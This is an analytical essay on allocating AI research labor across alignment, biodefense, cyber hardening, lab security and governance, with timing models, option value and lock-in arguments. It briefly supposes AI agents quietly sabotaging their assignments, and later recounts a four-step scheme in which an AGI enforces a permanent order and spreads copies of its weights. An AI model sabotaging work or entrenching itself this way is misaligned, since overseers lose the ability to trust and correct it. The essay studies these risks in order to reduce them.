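# Matching AI research labor to the risk expected to come first

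## What is being allocated, and what it means for a risk to come first

AI research labor is research and engineering work that AI systems do: writing and testing software, running experiments, searching code for flaws, analyzing results. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a great deal of it, and governments, charities and ordinary customers can buy some. In any one quarter the amount is fixed, so whoever commands it has to choose what it works on. Much of it goes into building better AI. Some of it can go toward reducing the dangers that AI brings, and there are five main candidates for that share:

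- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend;
- biodefense, meaning protection against natural and engineered disease;
- cyber hardening, which finds and fixes weaknesses in the software and networks that society depends on;
- laboratory security, which protects an AI developer's own models, research secrets and computers;
- governance capacity, the ability of governments and other institutions to understand, decide, agree, verify and enforce in time.

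The best portfolio, or division of AI research labor among these uses, depends on which danger arrives first, since protection that arrives after the harm is worth little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" will probably be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells such systems. The claim could also easily hold for one of the five uses and fail for another.

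### How much labor there is, and what limits it

A post that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives some of the most detailed public figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, citing the post, reports that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The post also introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

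In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in this sense, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. These are the company's own ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages, and they measure shares of work, not of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. The two numbers measure different things, and people are poor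 judges of their own productivity, but a gap that wide still suggests that much of the extra output does not turn into faster progress.

AI research labor has three limits, and the first is compute, the chips and electricity that models run on. Every agent uses compute that could instead train a new model or serve a paying customer. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure model use, was growing much faster than supply. If that continues, an hour of agent time will become more expensive, and outside buyers will be affected first.

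The second limit is model ability, which is more dependable for some work than for other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, oversight of training) and research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply to METR that its researchers had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (full reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An allocator therefore cannot assume that 1,000 agents will be equally useful on every task. They may be very useful on a task with a clear test of success, such as finding a software flaw, and much less useful where someone has to judge which question is worth asking.

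The last limit is the human time needed to direct and check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which described the problem as a case of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose agents do 90% of a project 12 times faster and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The whole project then goes about 5.7 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 10 times faster. Human attention also seems thinly spread in Anthropic's monitoring. Mint reports that one of the company's systems flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

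METR's evidence points partly the other way. The Indian Express reports that METR's researchers saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. The two accounts are compatible, because review can slow each step without stopping progress overall. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in detail.

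### The window

AI labor can help with safety only during a limited window, when models are capable enough to speed up safety work but not yet so dangerous that a single misuse or loss of control could be a catastrophe. Nobody can know in advance when this window will close, and it may close at different times for different dangers. A model might be able to guide a biological attack well before it could evade its developer's control, or the reverse.

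How long the window stays open depends on how fast capabilities grow, and the evidence from late 2026 is worrying. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (Rodriguez) reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from the company's use of its own AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current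 models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, with each faster generation speeding up the next, a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That would require AI to take over the contributions that METR thinks it cannot yet make alone. Still, an allocator who gives even modest weight to the possibility of having only a year or two has reason to prefer work that can finish in that time.

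### Accident, misuse, structure, and theft

In the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI risk into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division covers only the last step in the causal chain, the person or machine immediately before the harm. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers how technology shapes the incentives and pressures under which people act, and how those pressures shape the technology in turn.

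Their test is whether changing the behavior of one malicious user or one careless engineer would greatly reduce the risk. If it would, then misuse or accident describes the risk well. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. AI that made it easier to track missiles and submarines could put that ability in doubt, and a frightened state might then strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

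Three of the risks that matter for allocation follow from this division. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, mainly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Misalignment, the gravest form of accident, occurs when AI systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Structural disruption is harm from the way AI changes power, work and institutions, without any one malicious user or misaligned system. AI developers describe the risks in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make all of them worse.

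These categories overlap. The LessWrong post *why i hate the accident vs misuse ai x risk dichotomy* criticizes the two-way split, and readers who discussed it took its main worry to be negligence, meaning disasters that nobody intends but that someone should have prevented. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case that fits more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected in time. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better engineering or less pressure on the engineers might have saved the pedestrian. An allocator therefore can't tell from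 the name of a risk alone which kind of work would reduce it.

Weight theft needs its own entry. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Stealing them is a crime and so a sort of misuse, but most of the damage comes afterwards. Amodei observes in his November essay that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place. A thief doesn't have to keep those safeguards, monitor the model for signs of misalignment, or hold it back when something looks wrong. A rival state that acquires the model may also race harder. Because theft spreads every other risk to actors with fewer safeguards, laboratory security indirectly protects against all of those risks.

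### First, largest, least reversible, most reducible

People who say that a risk should have priority may mean any of four things: that it will come first, that it would do the most harm, that its harm would be the hardest to undo, or that AI labor could reduce it the most. People often shift between these meanings when they argue about portfolios.

The risk that comes first may be neither the largest nor the least reversible. In a hypothetical case, a government sees a 30% chance that AI-assisted ransomware will shut down hospitals within the year, with a likely toll of 500 lives. It sees a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million people, at least two years away. It also fears a loss of control over AI, at least four years away, from which humanity might never recover. The ransomware comes first, but the pandemic is a far larger risk than the ransomware, and the loss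 of control is the least reversible of the three. Some writers rank risks by irreversibility alone.

Now suppose that 1,000 agents working for a quarter could cut the ransomware risk from 30% to 20%, but the pandemic risk only from 1% to 0.99%, because vaccines need trials that software cannot speed up. The agents would reduce the probability of the ransomware risk far more, but working on the pandemic risk would save more lives in expectation, 1,000 compared with 50.

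It matters which risk comes first for two reasons. First, the pandemic work may be able to wait, since next year's agents will probably be more numerous and more able, while the hospitals need help now. Formal theories of what to work on first weigh the gains from waiting against the losses from delay. Second, an early disaster can take away the means of preventing later ones. The binding risk is the risk that, if nobody does more about it, will be the first to cause a catastrophe or to end the safe use of AI research labor. Safe use could end before anyone is harmed. For example, if a developer discovered that its agents were quietly sabotaging their assignments, it could no longer rely on them for biodefense or anything else.

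The binding risk can also change. Amodei holds that people's choices set the size of AI's risks, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Those choices also set the order of the risks. If a government secures its hospitals against ransomware, it delays that threat, and another risk comes first.

### Who decides, and what safety gets now

Developers have the most direct control because they decide how much compute goes to research and how much to customers, what their staff work on, and which model does which job. Anthropic used all of these powers in late 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also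 began a trial in which nobody may use a new frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable until 14 days after its training ends. Security and safety teams may use the model during that period, once the company has judged it safe for internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

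Governments can direct the AI labor they buy and set rules for the AI labor others use. Amodei wants a law that lengthens the 14 days to between 60 and 90 and lets a regulator extend that period. Funders, such as charitable foundations, can pay for model access and for the people who direct and check the work. Outside users, from university groups to security firms, choose their own projects within the developer's terms, but they work with weaker models because only the developer can assign the best AI labor while it is new. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has not released the models behind its speed-up.

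The most recent figures for the safety share also come from Anthropic. Mint reports that in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of the compute the company used for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for R&D that AI itself carried out, which is the nearest available measure of how much AI research labor goes to safety. It covers one week at one company, months before the staff moves. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, repeats Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power. The safety category is also narrow. The examples in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) are alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, so the 12% is little guide to how much labor goes to biodefense or to hardening other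 people's software. The published staff figures are counts of people moved, which can't be converted into a share without the size of the workforce.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so a larger share for safety must come from one of the other two. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also postpones better services for customers. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. Which source is better depends on how much customers' services would improve once the frontier period ends. In Gan's baseline, moving customers' compute into safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe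 from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions, so the results are better evidence about where to find the compute than about how much it would reduce risk. Gan also treats safety research as a single activity, so the model doesn't show how to divide it among different risks.

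## Early theory of what to work on first, 2002 to 2022

Between 2002 and 2022, a small group of researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), worked out the main ideas about how to divide protective work among several risks. They studied existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They had human labor in mind, but most of their reasoning also applies to AI agents.

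### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban will probably not stop somebody from developing a technology that would make a lot of money, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on destructive nanobots, tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild, might destroy humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying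 biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom also thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should come before advanced nanotechnology, even though both are dangerous. He reasoned that superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defenses against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Researchers still dispute the argument, which works only if the superintelligence is itself safe. But for any research portfolio, it is useful to ask whether solving one problem would make another easier, since the help may run in only one direction.

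Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for governments and research funders. They separate risk-increasing technologies, which it may pay to delay or halt, from risk-reducing ones, which it may pay to advance, and they divide the risk-reducing ones into three groups. One of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the paper, gives examples of each:

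- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for power plants, and so do the coded locks that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the dangerous technology basically as it was, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

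Alignment research is a safety technology in this scheme, while biodefense and cyber hardening are mostly defensive technologies. Laboratory security is closer to delay, since it keeps a dangerous technology from spreading. Governance capacity is hard to classify if "technology" means only devices and software. In the forum post presenting the preprint, the authors saw merit in a wider definition that includes methods and institutional design.

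The approach requires people to be able to tell in advance which technologies reduce risk and to change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable". The original version of *Differential technology development* adds that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea and keeps the same two conditions.

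People often misjudge what a technology will do, as Sandberg's cases show. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Judgments are more reliable when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Anyone could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than chemical explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to classify because they have many effects, both good and bad.

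Sandberg thinks it is usually easier to speed up protective technologies than to hold back dangerous ones. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted, and a single careless actor can defeat one. None of the bans he reviewed was fully effective. A protective technology can get started with one willing funder. He expects acceleration to work best when the technology acts directly on the problem, people agree on how to measure success, and a technical core already exists. Cyber hardening meets these conditions much better than governance capacity does. Inventing a protective technology does not ensure that people will use it properly. Military resentment delayed the coded locks on nuclear weapons for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

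Slowing the dangerous technology can still help, because it gives protective work time to finish. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a way to model this, in which a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate. That rate may fall as people use the technology more widely, in which case limiting its scale helps mitigation. But the extra time may help little, or even do harm, if the protective work is unproductive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a rule that caps risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, compared with full speed, when safety research is a quarter as productive as in the fitted baseline. The rule lowers the danger in any one month but makes it last many more months. However, whether a rule raises or lowers risk depends on the assumed safety technology and on the convention used to compare risks.

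Differential technological development later became the starting point for defensive acceleration. By itself, it only sorts technologies into those to advance and those to delay. An allocator with five technologies to advance and a limited number of agents also needs to know which to work on first.

### Which work to do early

Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. In his example, someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of AI was the critical one, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Work on a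 nearer problem wastes less effort because the problem is easier to see. Other things being equal, labor against a given risk is therefore worth more the closer the risk is.

Ord also gives reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, such as an education or a better-run organization, which leave more years of benefit if they come early.
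- Growth means using labor now to get more labor later. Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth is his term for work in stages, each of which must end before the next begins, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

He was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew had a time scale of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how that compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem. Overall, he advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

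That advice depended on a long wait. Ord was using surveys in which experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. Someone allocating labor in late 2026 who takes seriously a window of a year or two has much less time for growth to produce results. AI research labor also grows for commercial reasons, so the case for using early labor to create later labor is weaker than it was for a small movement of people. Course setting is still useful and takes little labor, since an hour spent checking which risk comes first can redirect thousands of agents.

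A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more specific work early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, but if it arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on it than if it arrives late. Because work has diminishing returns, an additional hour does the most good if the risk comes soon. The people working now are also the only ones who can help in that case. Ord added a postscript to his own essay saying that this effect can be large.

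Cotton-Barratt put the argument into a formula. S is the safety problem if human-level AI comes within 20 years, and L is the problem if it comes 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work, *v*, is the probability *p* of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. The chance added by one more hour is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline. With *n* for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is Ord's nearsightedness, the comparison is

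*v*(S)/*v*(L) = (*p*(S)/*p*(L)) × (*n*(S)/*n*(L)) × (*r*(L)/*r*(S)).

He collected estimates of the three ratios from FHI researchers. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. Work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that an early 1% increase in effort on a problem remains a 1% increase until the deadline. The last ratio then counts only past work, and its median was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

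The estimates behind these results are weak. Each ratio had only five to eight estimates, and they varied widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that using another person's estimates, or a different rate of diminishing returns, could reverse the conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, a reader objected that unmistakable signposts may come before superhuman AI, so people could wait for them before committing. That objection is fair if the signposts leave years to act, but weaker if they leave only months.

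Even with these doubts, an allocator should consider how much work each risk will receive before it strikes, as well as how likely the risk is. The formula also implies that an allocator should eventually stop favoring one risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same argument about delaying AI so that alignment research can continue. The first years of delay may be worth a great deal, but each further year of research reduces risk by less than the one before. Eventually, the chance that someone builds another dangerous technology during a year of delay adds more risk than that year's alignment research removes.

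### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt later worked on how to divide effort within a single risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

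*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe happens, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that it then kills everyone.

Because the three numbers multiply, halving any of them halves the total. Suppose *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, so that *p* is 0.5%. Cutting *c* by five percentage points halves the risk, while cutting *g* by five points reduces it by only a tenth. The allocator should therefore ask which factor the available labor can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, this rules out response, because an impact that causes a catastrophe at all will almost certainly cause a global one. For most risks, each layer has some easy improvements and then gets harder to improve, so a large budget should be spread across all three. A small budget may run out before it has used up the best options in a single layer.

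Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide resources between different risks, though they note that giving each risk its own *c*, *g* and *e* would be a straightforward extension. They also give an example of how an early disaster can weaken the defenses against a later one. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs. The congestion had closed off the separate taxi routes that would normally have kept the planes apart. Similarly, a pandemic or a major cyberattack could leave governments and laboratories less able to deal with a misaligned AI system a year later.

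### A two-period model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what these ideas imply when the order of two risks is known. Risk A can strike only at the end of period 1, and risk B only at the end of period 2. Each has probability 0.2 × exp(−0.01 × labor spent on it), which is 20% if nobody works on it and halves with every 69 units of labor. There are 100 units of labor in period 1 and 400 in period 2. Survival means avoiding both risks.

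All 400 late units go to B, because A has passed by then. The only decision is how to divide the early 100. If *x* units go to A, B ends up with 500 − *x*, and

survival = (1 − 0.2e^(−0.01*x*)) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.01(500 − *x*))).

| Early labor on A | Early labor on B | Risk A | Risk B | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7.4% | 0.4% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 87.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% |

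Putting all the early labor on A is best. If B came first, the table would be the same with the letters swapped, and all the early labor should go to B. The rule therefore depends on knowing which comes first, and an allocator who does not know needs a different calculation.

This is because one more unit of labor on a risk with remaining probability *p* raises the chance of survival by a proportion of about 0.01 × *p*/(1 − *p*), so the next unit should go to whichever risk will be more probable after all the labor it will receive. Risk B will get 400 units later regardless, so even the last of the 100 early units does about 22 times as much good on A as on B. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, the ratio would be about 4 (B's 400 units to A's 100), which still favors A.

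Work on the later risk, B, can wait because labor grows. With that growth, all the early labor should go to A even if A began at only 1% and B stayed at 20%. With no growth, and 100 units in each period, putting all the early labor on A is only slightly better than an even split, with 85.8% survival compared with 83.9%. The rule fails if labor shrinks. With only 40 units in period 2, the best plan moves 30 early units to B and gives 81.1% survival, compared with 80.2% for putting everything on A. A charity that buys agent time at rising prices could see its labor shrink this way even while the big developers' supply grows.

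The model also shows that Ord's advice about growth applies when the extra labor arrives before the risks strike. Suppose the early 100 units could instead double the later labor to 800. If both risks struck at the end of period 2, this investment would raise survival from 96.7% to 99.3% with the labor divided evenly between them. If A struck at the end of period 1, survival would be only 80.0% with the same investment, because the extra labor would arrive too late to help against A.

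### Slow work and weak early labor

The assumption that work on B can wait is the most doubtful part of the model. Some work is slow or sequential, such as clinical trials, treaty negotiations or the construction of secure buildings, and extra agents in period 2 may not be able to speed it up. Suppose B needs 20 units of groundwork in period 1, and without it each late unit of labor on B accomplishes only a quarter as much. If all the early labor goes to A, the 400 late units do the work of 100, and survival falls from 92.3% to 85.8%. Putting 20 early units into the groundwork and 80 into A gives 90.7%. The even split is still lower, at 87.7%, which is unchanged because it puts more than enough early labor into B to cover the groundwork.

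How much early labor to reserve for groundwork on the later risk depends on how much value late labor would lose without it. In this example, reserving 20 units is worthwhile if that loss would be more than about 43%. If the loss would be three quarters, as above, the groundwork would be worth doing even if it took up to about 64 of the 100 early units. Ord's uncertainty about serial depth therefore matters a lot. Someone allocating labor who knows the order of the risks still has to find out which tasks against the later risk cannot wait, and how much damage a late start would do.

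The other doubtful assumption is that early labor is effective on A. The first risk may require work that today's agents do badly. Suppose each unit of early labor is fully effective on B but only a tenth as effective on A. Survival is then 81.6% if all early labor goes to A and 79.9% if it all goes to B. A is still the better choice because B will have plenty of labor later. Putting all early labor on B does better only if that labor is less than about 1% as effective on A.

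But weak labor achieves little, so improving it first may be better. If 30 of the early units could build tools and checks that raised effectiveness on A from a tenth to a half, the remaining 70 would bring the chance of survival to 85.6%. This is Ord's self-improvement on a shorter time scale, and it helps only because the improvement comes before A occurs.

The two complications are worse together. If early labor is a tenth as effective on A, and B also needs its 20 units of groundwork, putting everything on A gives 75.9%, less than the 79.9% from putting everything on B. Doing the groundwork and spending the other 80 units on A gives 81.3%.

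## Irreversibility as a way to rank risks

The two-period model treated both disasters as equally final, since survival meant avoiding both. But societies recover from some disasters and not from others. Another way to allocate labor is to prioritize the risk whose harm nobody could undo, even when another risk will arrive sooner.

### Option value

The rule comes from the economics of conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied irreversible decisions made before better information arrives. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often simplify such a problem by replacing each uncertain benefit with its expected value, the average weighted by probability. Henry proved that planners who do this will make irreversible decisions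 too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because they leave out the value of being able to change their minds. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The simplest version is in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the next period, when the benefits will be known. Development is permanent. If *B*(1) is the second-period benefit of developed land and *B*(0) that of undeveloped land, then

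option value = E[max(*B*(0), *B*(1))] − max(E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]),

where E means the expected value as seen from today. The first term is the average result if the planner learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is the result if the planner has to pick on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because choosing with the facts in hand cannot do worse on average than choosing without them.

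The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a new model's weights, a permanent step because anyone can keep a copy. In this invented example, publishing now brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year, tests will reveal whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. If it can't, which has a 70% chance, a public model is worth 100 next year. If it can, which has a 30% chance, a public model does 150 of damage. Keeping the weights private is worth 0. The average value of a public model next year is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or 25.

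| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Wait, then decide on today's averages | 25 |
| Wait, then publish only if the tests find no danger | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

A developer who compares only the first two plans will publish now, but one who intends to use the tests should wait. The option value is 70 − 25, or 45, so publishing now would be better only if this year's benefit were more than 45. If the tests caught a dangerous model only half the time, the option value would fall to 22.5, and with no tests it would be zero. As Fisher points out, waiting is valuable only if people will learn something while they are still free to act on it.

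An irreversible catastrophe removes later choices, as an irreversible planning decision does, although nobody chooses the catastrophe. Preventing one lets people use what they learn afterwards, along with the larger and more capable supply of AI labor that will probably exist by then. That labor could help people rebuild after a repairable disaster, but it could do nothing about a permanent one.

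Option value has limits as a guide. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Protective spending can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is equipment with only one use, which would include a vaccine factory built for the wrong disease. Agents are more flexible because an allocator can reassign them next quarter.

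### Loss without recovery

Irreversibility alone can't rank risks, since many permanent losses are small. A demolished church is gone for good, but few people would put saving it ahead of preventing a pandemic. The philosophers who made permanence central to ranking risks were thinking of losses that are also enormous. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, for instance, requires any damage short of extinction to be drastic as well as permanent.

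*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. It could be extinction, a collapse of civilization from which nobody can rebuild, or a dystopia that nobody can escape. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of survivors who remain foragers forever on a ruined planet and a totalitarian regime that enslaves the whole world.

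Ord's main practical point is that people normally learn by trial and error, but they can't try again after an existential catastrophe. There are also no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence. He concedes that institutions that try never to fail even once may overreact, becoming so restrictive that they damage humanity's prospects in another way.

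Economists treat option value as one quantity to weigh against others, but Bostrom's Maxipok principle makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for altruists who care equally about all periods of time. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), arguing that Maxipok would be right only if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, with little in between. *Against Maxipok*, their summary, adds that people can influence whether any values and institutions become permanent, which ones do, and when. A supporter of Maxipok can reply that most harmful kinds of permanence would destroy so much value that they already count as existential catastrophes. The dispute matters most for governance capacity, because a mediocre world order that lasted forever would be a serious loss on MacAskill and Assadi's view but might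 not count at all on Bostrom's.

### How an outcome could become permanent

Political systems have always changed eventually, so it is reasonable to doubt that any could last forever. MacAskill addresses this doubt in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is interested in path dependence, where the long-run outcome depends on how earlier events happened to go, and he uses the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By that definition, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change over time. For example, a society could be locked into endless cycles of boom and bust.

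Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's central argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors wanted other things, or their officials and soldiers disobeyed. A dominant power with AGI could avoid all of this in four steps, as MacAskill recounts them:

1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
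2. Give it the means of enforcement, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of its weights in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that its successors have not drifted from the goal.

He compares the last step to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. Two rival states could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's military AI was built to do.

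MacAskill adds other mechanisms. Rulers might live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine, and might design the next generation's values so that nobody wants to rebel. The shocks that used to upset regimes could also become rarer as undiscovered technologies run out and a single power removes its rivals. Even without a single power, technology that strongly favored defenders could freeze the division of territory that existed when it arrived.

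A ruler would not need all this at the start. A government that can secure itself for 10 years might use that time to find a way of securing the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. It implies that the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is his own judgment, and he does not derive it in the essay. The argument about AGI is stronger than the figure, but it depends on people being able to give an AGI a precise goal and keep it pursuing that goal, which is the unsolved problem of alignment.

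### How the risks compare

A cyberattack is usually the easiest disaster to repair. Engineers can restore hospital records from backups, reopen payment systems and replace damaged machines. These repairs do not bring back patients who died in the meantime, so a "reversible" disaster is one that society can recover from, even if some victims cannot.

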